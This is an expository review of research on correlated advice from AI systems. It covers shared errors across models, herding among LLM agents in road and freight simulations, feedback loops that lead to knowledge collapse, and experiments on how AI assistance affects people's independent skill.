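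With N = 1,000,000 and p = 0.5, the northern motorway gets 500,000 drivers on average. If the drivers choose independently, r = 0 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 500, so the count is within 1,500 of the average on nearly every morning. If r = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 50,000, a hundred times as large, although a correlation that small would be hard to notice between any two drivers.

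A small shared influence can produce a correlation of 0.01. Suppose a tenth of the drivers use the same navigation app, which picks one of the motorways at random each morning and sends all its users there. Two drivers' choices are linked only if both use the app, so the average correlation is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The northern motorway then gets about 550,000 drivers on half of the mornings and about 450,000 on the rest. If it can carry 510,000, it jams on about half of the mornings, whereas it would almost never jam if all the drivers chose independently.

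If drivers chose independently, the standard deviation would shrink as a share of the total as their number grew, but with a constant correlation of 0.01 it stays at 5% of all drivers, whether there are a million or a hundred million. If everyone followed one shared adviser as closely as the person in Oberman's example ends up doing, the correlation would be about 0.22, and the standard deviation for a million drivers would be about 237,000.

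Mori and Johnson conclude that correlation raises the risk of overload. This holds in their example, where four agents share a resource that can serve two, and each requests it half of the time. Independent agents overload it 31% of the time, and agents that always choose alike overload it 50% of the time. In larger groups, correlation can make overloads rarer but much worse. Suppose a thousand agents each request a resource 10% of the time, and it can serve 100. If they choose independently, demand exceeds capacity nearly half of the time, usually by a little. If they always choose alike, demand exceeds capacity only 10% of the time, but it is then ten times capacity.

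The most important assumption is that the correlation extends across the whole population. People have always copied their friends, but in a population of a million drivers, one who copies three friends has no link with the other 999,996, so the average correlation is close to zero. A popular assistant could link people who have never met. But a shared adviser can also reduce the swings. If the navigation app sent half of its users each way, the number of drivers on each road would vary slightly less than if they all chose independently. Identical advice is harmful here because a road gets worse as more people choose it. A million people could safely follow the same advice on treating a burn, provided the advice was right.

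### How much a second opinion is worth

The same arithmetic shows how much people gain by consulting several AI systems. Suppose k advisers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is r. The error of their average has the same variance as it would with

k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

independent advisers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, credit the formula itself to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965.

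Ten advisers count as ten independent ones if r = 0, but as only 1.8 if r = 0.5. At r = 0.5, adding more advisers would never bring the total above two, because the limit is 1/r. Measured correlations for AI can be higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 among three AI forecasters, which by this formula makes them equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

Fortuna and Bertalanič explain why averaging helps so little by splitting each answer's error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to the same question and a part that varies from answer to answer. Taking the mean or median cancels the varying part but leaves the shared part unchanged. In their data, the shared part is so large that thirty answers from one model count as about 1.1 independent answers. Removing the shared error requires outside information, such as a set of similar questions with known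 answers, or a change to the models themselves.

The effective number can also be too high. Correlation measures how errors vary together, so it misses an error that never varies. If five assistants overestimate every building cost by the same 20% but their remaining errors are independent, the formula would count them as five advisers, even though a homeowner who averaged their estimates would still be 20% too high. The formula also assumes that the advisers are equally accurate. When one is much better than the rest, people may do best by listening only to that one.

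### Two firms and one algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a more accurate adviser is not always a better one to share, even under ordinary conditions. This differs from the problem discussed so far, in which sharing an adviser does harm because the adviser is sometimes wrong, and greater accuracy should therefore help.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluator, who ranks the candidates independently of the other firm's evaluator, or buy a ranking from an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

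A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any employer. Rankings come from the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, which divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. The factor is 2 for the human evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm, so an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60% of the time. The expected value of a firm's hire is as follows.

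| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

A firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms use it. Each then gets 1.239, but each would have got 1.241 if both had kept their evaluators.

The loss comes from the firm that hires second. When both firms switch to the algorithm, the first to hire gains 0.049, because the algorithm is better at picking the top candidate. The second loses 0.054, because it has to take the runner-up from the same ranking. If the algorithm underrated the best candidate, the second firm is likely to miss them too, whereas an independent evaluator might have noticed them. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox in traffic, where a new road can make everyone's journey longer.

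Their theorem is that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though their combined results would be better without it. The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second on the same list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm chooses less accurately. The Mallows model always meets both conditions. In Plackett–Luce, another common model of noisy rankings, the second firm does equally well whether it shares the first firm's ranking or uses an independent one of the same accuracy. Sharing a ranking therefore does no harm in that model, and firms should use the most accurate one they can get.

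The loss is often tiny. In the case above it is about 0.2%, and it occurs only if the algorithm's factor is between about 2.14 and 2.22. With a factor of 3, both firms would be clearly better off sharing the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan report an example with three firms in which each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551, and another with two firms in which the total falls by about 4%. They note that if a bad hire can cost a firm more than the hire brings in, the total can go from positive to negative.

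*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proved that if no hire has negative value, firms choosing their advisers selfishly get at least half of the value they could get under the best possible arrangement, however many firms and advisers there are. If at least half of the value in the best arrangement comes from candidates whom earlier firms also hire in the selfish outcome, the selfish outcome already contains that half. Otherwise, more than half comes from candidates who are still available when a firm's turn comes. The firms could collect that value by switching advisers one at a time, and since no firm gains by switching, they must already be getting at least as much. The result requires that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Advisers with a systematic bias can do more damage, and in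 the extreme there is no limit to it.

A guarantee of half protects against disaster and little more, but the model also leaves out several ways firms could avoid the loss. The result assumes that the shared algorithm provides a single opinion and that every firm follows it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared algorithm could contain many independent judgements and reproduce whatever the separate evaluators would have done. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically when firms take into account that others see the same ranking. For example, a small company might skip the top name on the list because it expects five larger companies to be interviewing that person already.

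Markets can also counteract crowding. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) models a freight market in which AI agents choose carriers, and prices, capacities and ratings respond to those choices. On the first day the agents crowd onto the same carriers, as the simpler models predict. How long the crowding lasts depends on the market's institutions, not on which AI models the shippers use. By contrast, people who ask a chatbot how to handle a quarrel with a landlord cannot tell from a price that everyone else got the same answer. The losses could also go unnoticed for a long time, since Kleinberg and Raghavan's effect involves no breakdown that would draw attention to it.

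### Learning from an AI that learned from people

All these models assume that the adviser's knowledge does not change. In reality, people learn from AI, and developers train the next AI partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), following a 2025 paper by Peterson, defines "knowledge collapse" as a gradual narrowing of the information available to people.

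*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop with one AI and N − 1 people trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. In each round, every person makes a new, imperfect measurement. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result, and each person combines that announcement with their own measurements. People treat the AI as an independent source, although its belief came partly from them, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then combines these updated beliefs, and people count the same evidence again in the next round.

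Let λ1 be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, λ2 the weight that each person gives to the AI's, and N − 1 the number of people. When people's confidence passes through the AI and back to them, it is multiplied by (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2. If this product is below 1, the returned confidence shrinks with each loop and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the returned confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount of evidence per round. Early errors then outweigh everything that people learn later, and the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, each loop returns 81% of the confidence if both weights are 0.09, and 121% if both are 0.11.

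Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition, but it depends heavily on how the AI weighs people's views. If the AI gives each of the 100 people a weight of one hundredth, as in a plain average, the number becomes λ2. The group then gets stuck only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Any value other than the exact truth also counts as a "false" belief in this model, and the average of 100 early guesses might be quite close to the truth. The lock-in would be more serious if the early guesses shared a bias, but the model assumes they do not.

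The result depends on the assumption that people double count, treating the AI's repetition of their own views as independent evidence. People who knew that the AI was partly repeating them could discount its agreement, as a journalist discounts a second report from the same news agency. Qiu and colleagues also name forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data. In real conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models, they found that the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped after some new versions came out but in some cases rose over time.

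The speed of the loop may matter as well. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that pools people's beliefs. In this model, if the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn across a broad range of situations, though some ways do when it updates more slowly. Separate AI systems trained on local or specialised data help in every situation in the model, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse in at least one respect.

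Knowledge could also shrink because people stop looking for it. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. Working something out produces a little of each. A gardener who works out why her tomatoes keep dying learns about her own soil and adds slightly to what her neighbours know about tomatoes. If an AI tells her what to do in her own garden, she gets the tomatoes without experimenting, and her neighbours learn nothing from her.

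Each gardener is better off taking the advice, because most of the benefit of her experiments went to other people. But when everybody does this, general knowledge decays, and personal advice becomes less useful without it. In the model, general knowledge eventually disappears if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people cut their own efforts sharply enough in response. More accurate advice makes people better off up to a point, beyond which it can make them worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators might want to limit how accurate the advice is. In their model, better ways of collecting and sharing what people find out always help, and they make a collapse of general knowledge less likely.

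*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that people who stop experimenting leave others worse off, but it criticises two of the assumptions. The first, that AI cannot create general knowledge of its own, is in the paper's view increasingly difficult to defend. An AI that discovers why tomatoes die and publishes the answer would add to what the neighbours know, although they would then depend on the AI for it. The paper also considers deliberately imprecise AI mostly unworkable, since few companies would sell a worse product than their competitors.

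The other assumption is that people cut their efforts sharply when the advice improves. The collapse depends on how sharply, which Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure. The size of the cut probably differs a great deal between people who like finding things out and people who only want the result.

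## Tests of how alike AI systems are and what crowds of them do

A second opinion helps only if the second adviser tends to make different mistakes from the first. Researchers can test this for AI by asking many systems the same questions and comparing their errors. They can also study AI agents, which act on their own choices instead of only advising, by having many of them compete for the same road or lorries. Most of these tests find that AI systems are quite alike, but how alike depends a good deal on what researchers compare them with.

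### Agreement on wrong answers

Two accurate models often give the same answer because it is right. To exclude this, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They used results for 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. Each question had three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, from the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time, against 12.7% by chance.

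Models from the same company agreed more, as did models of similar size or with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so users can't avoid all shared errors by consulting assistants from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. If this pattern continues, better assistants will make fewer mistakes, but asking another assistant will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

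A majority vote among models can be less accurate on legal questions than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

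Kim and colleagues also simulated how this similarity could affect job applicants. Each firm ranked the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked people independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs, about 20% got none. Some of these people may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case the firms were right to reject them.

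Similarity between models helped some applicants. In a version where each firm had one vacancy, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the same few people received most of the offers and could choose. Firms did worst when they all used the same model. They did best with the latest models, even though these make more similar errors than models picked at random, so accuracy helped them more than variety did.

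### Forecasts and estimates

People often want advice about things nobody can look up, such as whether an event will happen. In Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A model's error on a question was its probability minus the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

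For comparison, Spiro cites earlier research that typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. By the effective-number formula, three people with correlations in that range count as 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters, while the three models count as about 1.2.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because on a yes-or-no question every forecaster's error contains the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters ignore the questions and each pick a probability at random between 0 and 1, and half of the events happen. Their forecasts have nothing in common. But both tend to be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors are correlated. The shared outcome has a variance of 1/4, and each forecast adds 1/12 of its own, which gives a correlation of

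(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models are alike. The figure of 1.2 still describes how little a user would gain by averaging the three, but it reflects unpredictable events as well as shared mistakes. A fair comparison would need the same correlation for individual people on the same 568 questions, which Spiro does not give. He reports that the Metaculus crowd had an average squared error of 0.084, against 0.161 for the best model. Some of the models' error was therefore avoidable, at least for people who could follow the news. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, and averaging their forecasts cannot correct that.

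Questions about quantities avoid the problem of the shared outcome, because the right answer doesn't depend on chance. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that thirty answers from one model count as about 1.1 independent ones. When they compared single answers from different models, the errors correlated at 0.59, so thirty such answers would count as about 1.65. All fifteen models overestimated quantities below around two million and underestimated larger ones, but this pattern explained only about 17% of the error that a model's answers to the same question shared. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams made from each model alone, but none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than the best single-model team.

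Over three rounds of discussion, in which the models saw one another's estimates and revised their own, the spread of answers within a team shrank by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed. Someone who saw only the final round might reasonably, but wrongly, take the near-perfect agreement as a sign that the answers were right.

These were fairly small models that anyone can download. Larger commercial models also tend to agree, with exceptions. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made very similar predictions on 113 Metaculus questions, while Grok 4 differed more. The researchers then looked for the best team of five forecasts, on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, while excluding GPT-5 or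 Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, even though Grok 4 was only third in accuracy. The researchers work for a company that builds forecasting systems, and the sample is small enough that the exact figures could easily change. Still, a second AI opinion can be worth having if the user picks the right pair of models, though most users have no way of knowing which pairs those are.

### How varied one system's answers are

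Advice can also be correlated because a single popular system tells all its users the same few things. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured this for 27 systems from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families. They asked each system about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, wording the request 200 different ways for each topic. They then used software to split the answers into about 70 million claims and group those with the same meaning.

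If p(i) is the share of claims that fall into group i, their measure of variety is

D = exp(−Σ p(i) × ln p(i))

This score is the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the claims the system made. A system that made two claims equally often would score 2, but one that made the first claim 90% of the time and the second 10% would score about 1.4.

Newer versions gave more varied answers than older ones in every family except Qwen, which counts against the idea that AI systems are steadily becoming more uniform. But every system's answers were less varied than the results of an ordinary web search. GPT-5 had the highest average score for variety among the systems, 2,621, while the top 40 pages from a Google search scored 3,110. The search results were 18.7% more varied than GPT-5's answers, which puts GPT-5 about 16% below the search. The University of Copenhagen's press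 release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reverses the comparison and puts GPT-5 18.7% below Google. The true gap is probably larger than either figure, because the method underestimates the variety of the search results.

Systems gave more varied answers when they could draw on web pages, and larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more and so repeat the same claims. Smaller models may instead score higher because they make more things up, since a false claim raises the score as much as a true one. The score also measures variety across 200 requests, so someone who asks a chatbot once sees far less of it, but so does someone who searches once and opens a single page.

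On topics tied to a particular country, the systems' answers also reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language one in five of the eight countries compared. In the other three, the difference was not significant. The requests were in English, so this may not hold for people who ask in other languages. But a student who asks in English about an event in another country is more likely to get English speakers' account of it, whichever of these systems she uses.

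### How much agreement to expect

Whether two systems agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect if they had nothing in common. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show that the choice of this baseline can determine the result. Garg and Raghavan had earlier helped raise concern about monoculture, Garg through the study of wrong answers described above and Raghavan through the model of two firms that share a hiring algorithm.

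Suppose two students sit an exam in which half of the questions are easy and half are hard. Each student answers 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones correctly, so each scores 50%. Even without copying, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of the questions, because they find the same questions hard. Someone who knew only their scores would expect them to match on 50%.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the Helm and Hugging Face results with a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is. They treated every answer option separately, so a wrong option that most models chose counted as a sign of difficulty rather than likeness. Most of the surprising agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

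This does not prove that the models are independent. The method has to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so it cannot distinguish a mistake that all the models share from a difficult question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, which is implausible for systems from one company. The similarity appeared only as they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement. They conclude that the Hugging Face models do share some errors beyond what difficulty explains, because the models group by who made them rather than by what they are good at, but they think the Helm data cannot settle the question.

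Raw agreement between models is a reasonable guide to how large the damage could be, because if a million people get the same wrong answer, their errors add up whether the question was hard or the models shared a quirk. It is a poor guide to how much of the damage is due to AI, because human advisers might have given the same wrong answer. To find that out, researchers would have to give the same questions to independent human advisers and measure how often they make the same mistakes, which none of these studies of errors did.

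### Two roads and one warning

Agreement can do harm even if nobody's information is wrong, as when a motorway jams because everyone took the same sensible advice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. They had 50 AI agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, choose between two identical roads every day for 60 simulated days. A road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on it, so everyone needed 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 if they all took the same road. Each agent knew these rules and its own travel times on the last five days, and was told to consider how others might react to the same information.

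The researchers compared four daily messages, with ten runs for each.

| Message to all agents | Typical mean travel time | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | About two-thirds changed roads each day |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes | They split fairly evenly |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers were likely to follow it | 95 minutes | About 96% used the same road |

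Without a message, the agents on the slow road all switched and met again on the other one. In the runs with a warning, if road B had been emptier, agents were told so, but also that many drivers were likely to switch to B and might congest it. Almost every agent therefore stayed on A, so the predicted rush didn't happen. A was jammed, B was nearly empty, and the next day's message was the same. With 47 agents on A and three on B, an agent on A needed 95 minutes and could have cut this to 26 by switching. Hardly any did so, and all ten groups were still stuck when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days. Each agent was trying to avoid traffic, and none needed a hidden goal for this to happen.

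The agents' similarity was dangerous only when combined with a message they all received. The same 50 agents did well with the plain tip. In groups of 20, the mean was 65 minutes when five agents got the warning and the others got yesterday's times, compared with 95 minutes when all 20 got the warning.

Other models reacted less strongly to the warning. It added about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither model's agents got stuck on one road. GPT-5.4 mini did better when it could reason before answering, averaging 70 and 75 minutes under the warning at two reasoning settings. But better reasoning doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because an agent that thinks about what others will do can still go wrong if they are all thinking the same thing. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck in every run at its default reasoning setting, even with the plain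 tip and no warning.

People handled the same game well. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 participants, who played in twelve groups of 20 and earned more if they travelled faster. Six groups saw the previous day's travel times, and six saw the tip with the warning. Both sets of groups averaged about 62 minutes, as expected if everyone flipped a coin, but the participants were not choosing at random. Some usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, and these habits were fairly stable, so they roughly cancelled out. Among AI agents that received the warning, 98 out of 100 followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of the days. Differences between people are a plausible reason for the balance, but the experiment did not test this directly, and only the people could earn a bonus.

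In another 24 groups, people and AI agents shared the roads, and all of them received the tip with the warning. Participants knew that some players were AI, but not how many. The agents avoided the recommended road, and people increasingly took it.

| Group | Mean time for people | Mean time for agents | Mean for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people and 5 agents | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
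| 10 people and 10 agents | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 5 people and 15 agents | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

The people could make up for five agents almost completely, but not for 15, because even if all five people took the empty road, the other road still carried three-quarters of the traffic. The average of 71 minutes is much better than the 96 minutes that groups of 20 agents needed on their own, but it does not show who was delayed. In a real city, the people who delegated the choice would presumably be stuck in the jam, while drivers who ignored their assistants would get home early. Those drivers would have little reason to complain, so the people best placed to notice the pattern might be the least likely to report it.

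### What disperses a crowd

On the two roads, agents that crowded together lost time but carried on. Crowding can have worse consequences in a market. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, by the same three researchers, 50 AI agents each had to send a load every day for 30 days. Each agent ranked its three preferred carriers from a list of up to 20. If a carrier was full, it turned the load away, and the load went to the agent's next choice. Carriers with too much demand raised their prices.

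On the first day, with all 20 carriers on the list, the three most popular received 79% of first choices on average. By the end of the month, the top three received 42%, still well above the 18% or so that random choice would have given them. In the run with the most extreme start, the first day's favourite fell from 74% of first choices to about 12%. When the researchers made prices respond more slowly, the favourite lost its lead later but ended up with much the same share, so the limits on capacity seem to have caused most of the shift. As choices spread out, the average price that shippers paid rose by about 80%.

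The market's rules mattered more than which company's model the shippers used, but the model also had some effect. GPT, Claude and Gemini agents all favoured the same carrier on the first day. By the end, the top three carriers had about half of the demand from Gemini agents and less than a third from Claude agents. Dividing the shippers among the three models made no clear difference to the concentration of demand, but showing how much room each carrier had left reduced it by about a third. All 50 agents used the same instruction template. Real companies would write their own instructions, so the researchers regard the crowding on the first day as an upper limit.

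A bestseller list gives latecomers a reason to join the crowd, whereas a rising price gives them a reason to go elsewhere. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted a well-known experiment called Music Lab, in which people could download unfamiliar songs and some of them could see how often others had done so. In the new version, 168,480 agents based on 13 models each chose four titles from a list of 48 new songs, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw how many recommendations each song already had, while the others saw no one else's choices.

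When agents could see the totals, songs that happened to do well early pulled ahead, and identical groups ended up with different hits. Results moved away from independent judgements about nine times as far among agents as among people, or four times as far when the list put the most popular songs first. In 15 of the 16 human groups that saw the totals, later downloads matched the songs' own appeal better than earlier ones did, but the AI groups showed no consistent improvement of this kind. More capable models and those that reason before answering followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result when the list was in order of popularity. The comparison with people is rough because they had listened to the music, while the agents had read lyrics.

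### People who only take advice

In all of these simulations the AI makes the choice, but people who ask an AI for advice can ignore it, so their choices are less alike than the advice they get. As in the motorway example, two people's choices are linked only when both follow the advice. Even a weak link of this kind can cause serious jams in a large city, but the simulations do not measure how often people follow advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) cites research in which people often gave too much weight to their own estimates and too little to advice, but also research in which a majority opinion swayed them. People also describe their problems in their own words, so they may get more varied advice than agents that all have the same instructions.

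The all-human groups in the road experiment come closest to a test of shared advice. In six of these groups, everyone saw the same tip and warning, and most said it influenced them, but the traffic stayed balanced. However, the message said that many other drivers would see it. A chatbot's answer is private, so its user has much less reason to suspect that thousands of others have just read the same thing, and so less reason to do something different.

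Spiro looked for signs that AI's errors had already spread to human forecasters. For 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the AI models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But it had also moved towards the actual outcomes, and after allowing for this he found no significant movement towards the AI models' forecasts.

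This result is weak evidence either way, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated. The second forecast also came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, before the release of the models that produced the AI forecasts. Even if some forecasters had copied an early chatbot, they could not have copied those models.

His other test compared the topics on which people and AI models made mistakes. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's errors across five topics closely resembled the models' (a correlation of 0.87). Both greatly overestimated the chances of events in technology, for example. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what one would expect if people had been copying AI. With so few topics, and only 60 questions from the later period, the change could easily be chance. Spiro attributes the earlier resemblance to the models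 having learned these biases from people. If so, an AI asked to check someone's hunch may confirm it because the AI learned from people who had the same hunch.

Metaculus forecasters are also unlikely to show such influence. They are experienced, and as a crowd they were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. Spiro suggests repeating the test with less expert forecasters and giving AI help to a randomly chosen group of them, which would separate the AI's influence from the effect of news that reaches everyone.

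## Studies that take the AI away

People's dependence on an AI becomes clear only when they have to work without it. To test for it, researchers can let people do a task with AI for a while, take the AI away, and measure how well they do alone. They then compare the results with those of people who never had the AI, or with the same people's results from before they had it.

These comparisons answer different questions. Suppose two people learn to bake, and only one of them asks an assistant at every step. If that person later bakes worse bread alone, they may have learned less than the other rather than lost any skill. Comparing people with their earlier selves can show a real decline, but other things also change over time. A doctor gains experience, for example, or starts to see older patients. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, warns against treating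 the gap between what people can do with and without a tool on the same day as evidence that using it has reduced their skill. That gap shows how useful the tool is, since an accountant is slower without a spreadsheet even if her arithmetic is as good as ever.

Surveys are easier to run, but people often misjudge what AI does to them. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) asked students who had studied a topic without AI how many percentage points it would have added to their scores on a test a week later. They guessed 25.5 on average, but the measured effect was 3.9. Students who had been free to use AI guessed 3.0, so trying it may make people more realistic. Experience doesn't always help, though. The same paper cites a study in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.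 People who say that they think less critically with AI, or that they could not cope without it, may also be misjudging its effect.

### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In each, one group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while a control group worked without AI. The assistant already had every problem and its solution, so people could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

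| Experiment | Solved unaided, after AI | Solved unaided, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues wanted to leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could get the answers from the AI and stay in. This rule and a simple attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The people left in the control group were therefore probably better at fractions to begin with than those left in the AI group.

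For the second experiment, the researchers gave everyone three easy fraction problems before the AI was available and used the results to decide whom to leave out. This time they excluded similar shares of both groups, about 12% and 13%. They also gave the control group a sidebar showing solutions these people had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the AI, in case the sudden change on the screen was distracting. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Six points is the better estimate for fractions. The reading experiment, which also tested people before the AI was available, found a larger gap of 13 points and a significant difference in skipping.

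Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. They tested neither explanation. A simpler explanation is that the control group had more practice. The low stakes may matter too, since people who lose nothing by skipping a problem may give up on one they could have solved. Students in a real exam would presumably try harder, so the gap might be smaller.

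### Answers and hints

The loss was concentrated among people who used the AI to get answers. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly done this, and they solved 65% of the unaided problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. All these groups had done about equally well before the AI was available.

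People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this result doesn't show that asking for answers caused the loss. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used it, solved 89% of the problems, while the control group solved 77%. Neither group used AI, so the difference must come from the kind of people who choose not to use it, or from chance. People who ask for hints may also differ from people who ask for answers.

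A school experiment avoids this problem by assigning the kind of help at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly a thousand high school students, some of whom practised mathematics with one of two tutors based on GPT-4. One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while the other gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. The experiment covered four 90-minute sessions at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

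While students had the AI, the ordinary version raised their practice grades by 48% and the hint version by 127%. Once the researchers took it away, students who had used the ordinary version got grades 17% lower than students who had never had AI. The hint version largely avoided this loss, but despite their higher practice grades, students who had used it seem to have been no better at working alone than students who had practised without AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who had used AI were too optimistic about how well they were learning.

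Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, that steered randomly chosen users of an AI tool towards learning from it. Steering raised later test scores in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. A gain of 0.25 would move an average student ahead of about 60% of the class. In one of the other two experiments, a tutor designed to guide students did no better than ChatGPT. In the other, written advice made students paste fewer questions into the AI but didn't raise their exam scores. How people use AI seems to affect what they learn, but telling them to use it well is not always enough.

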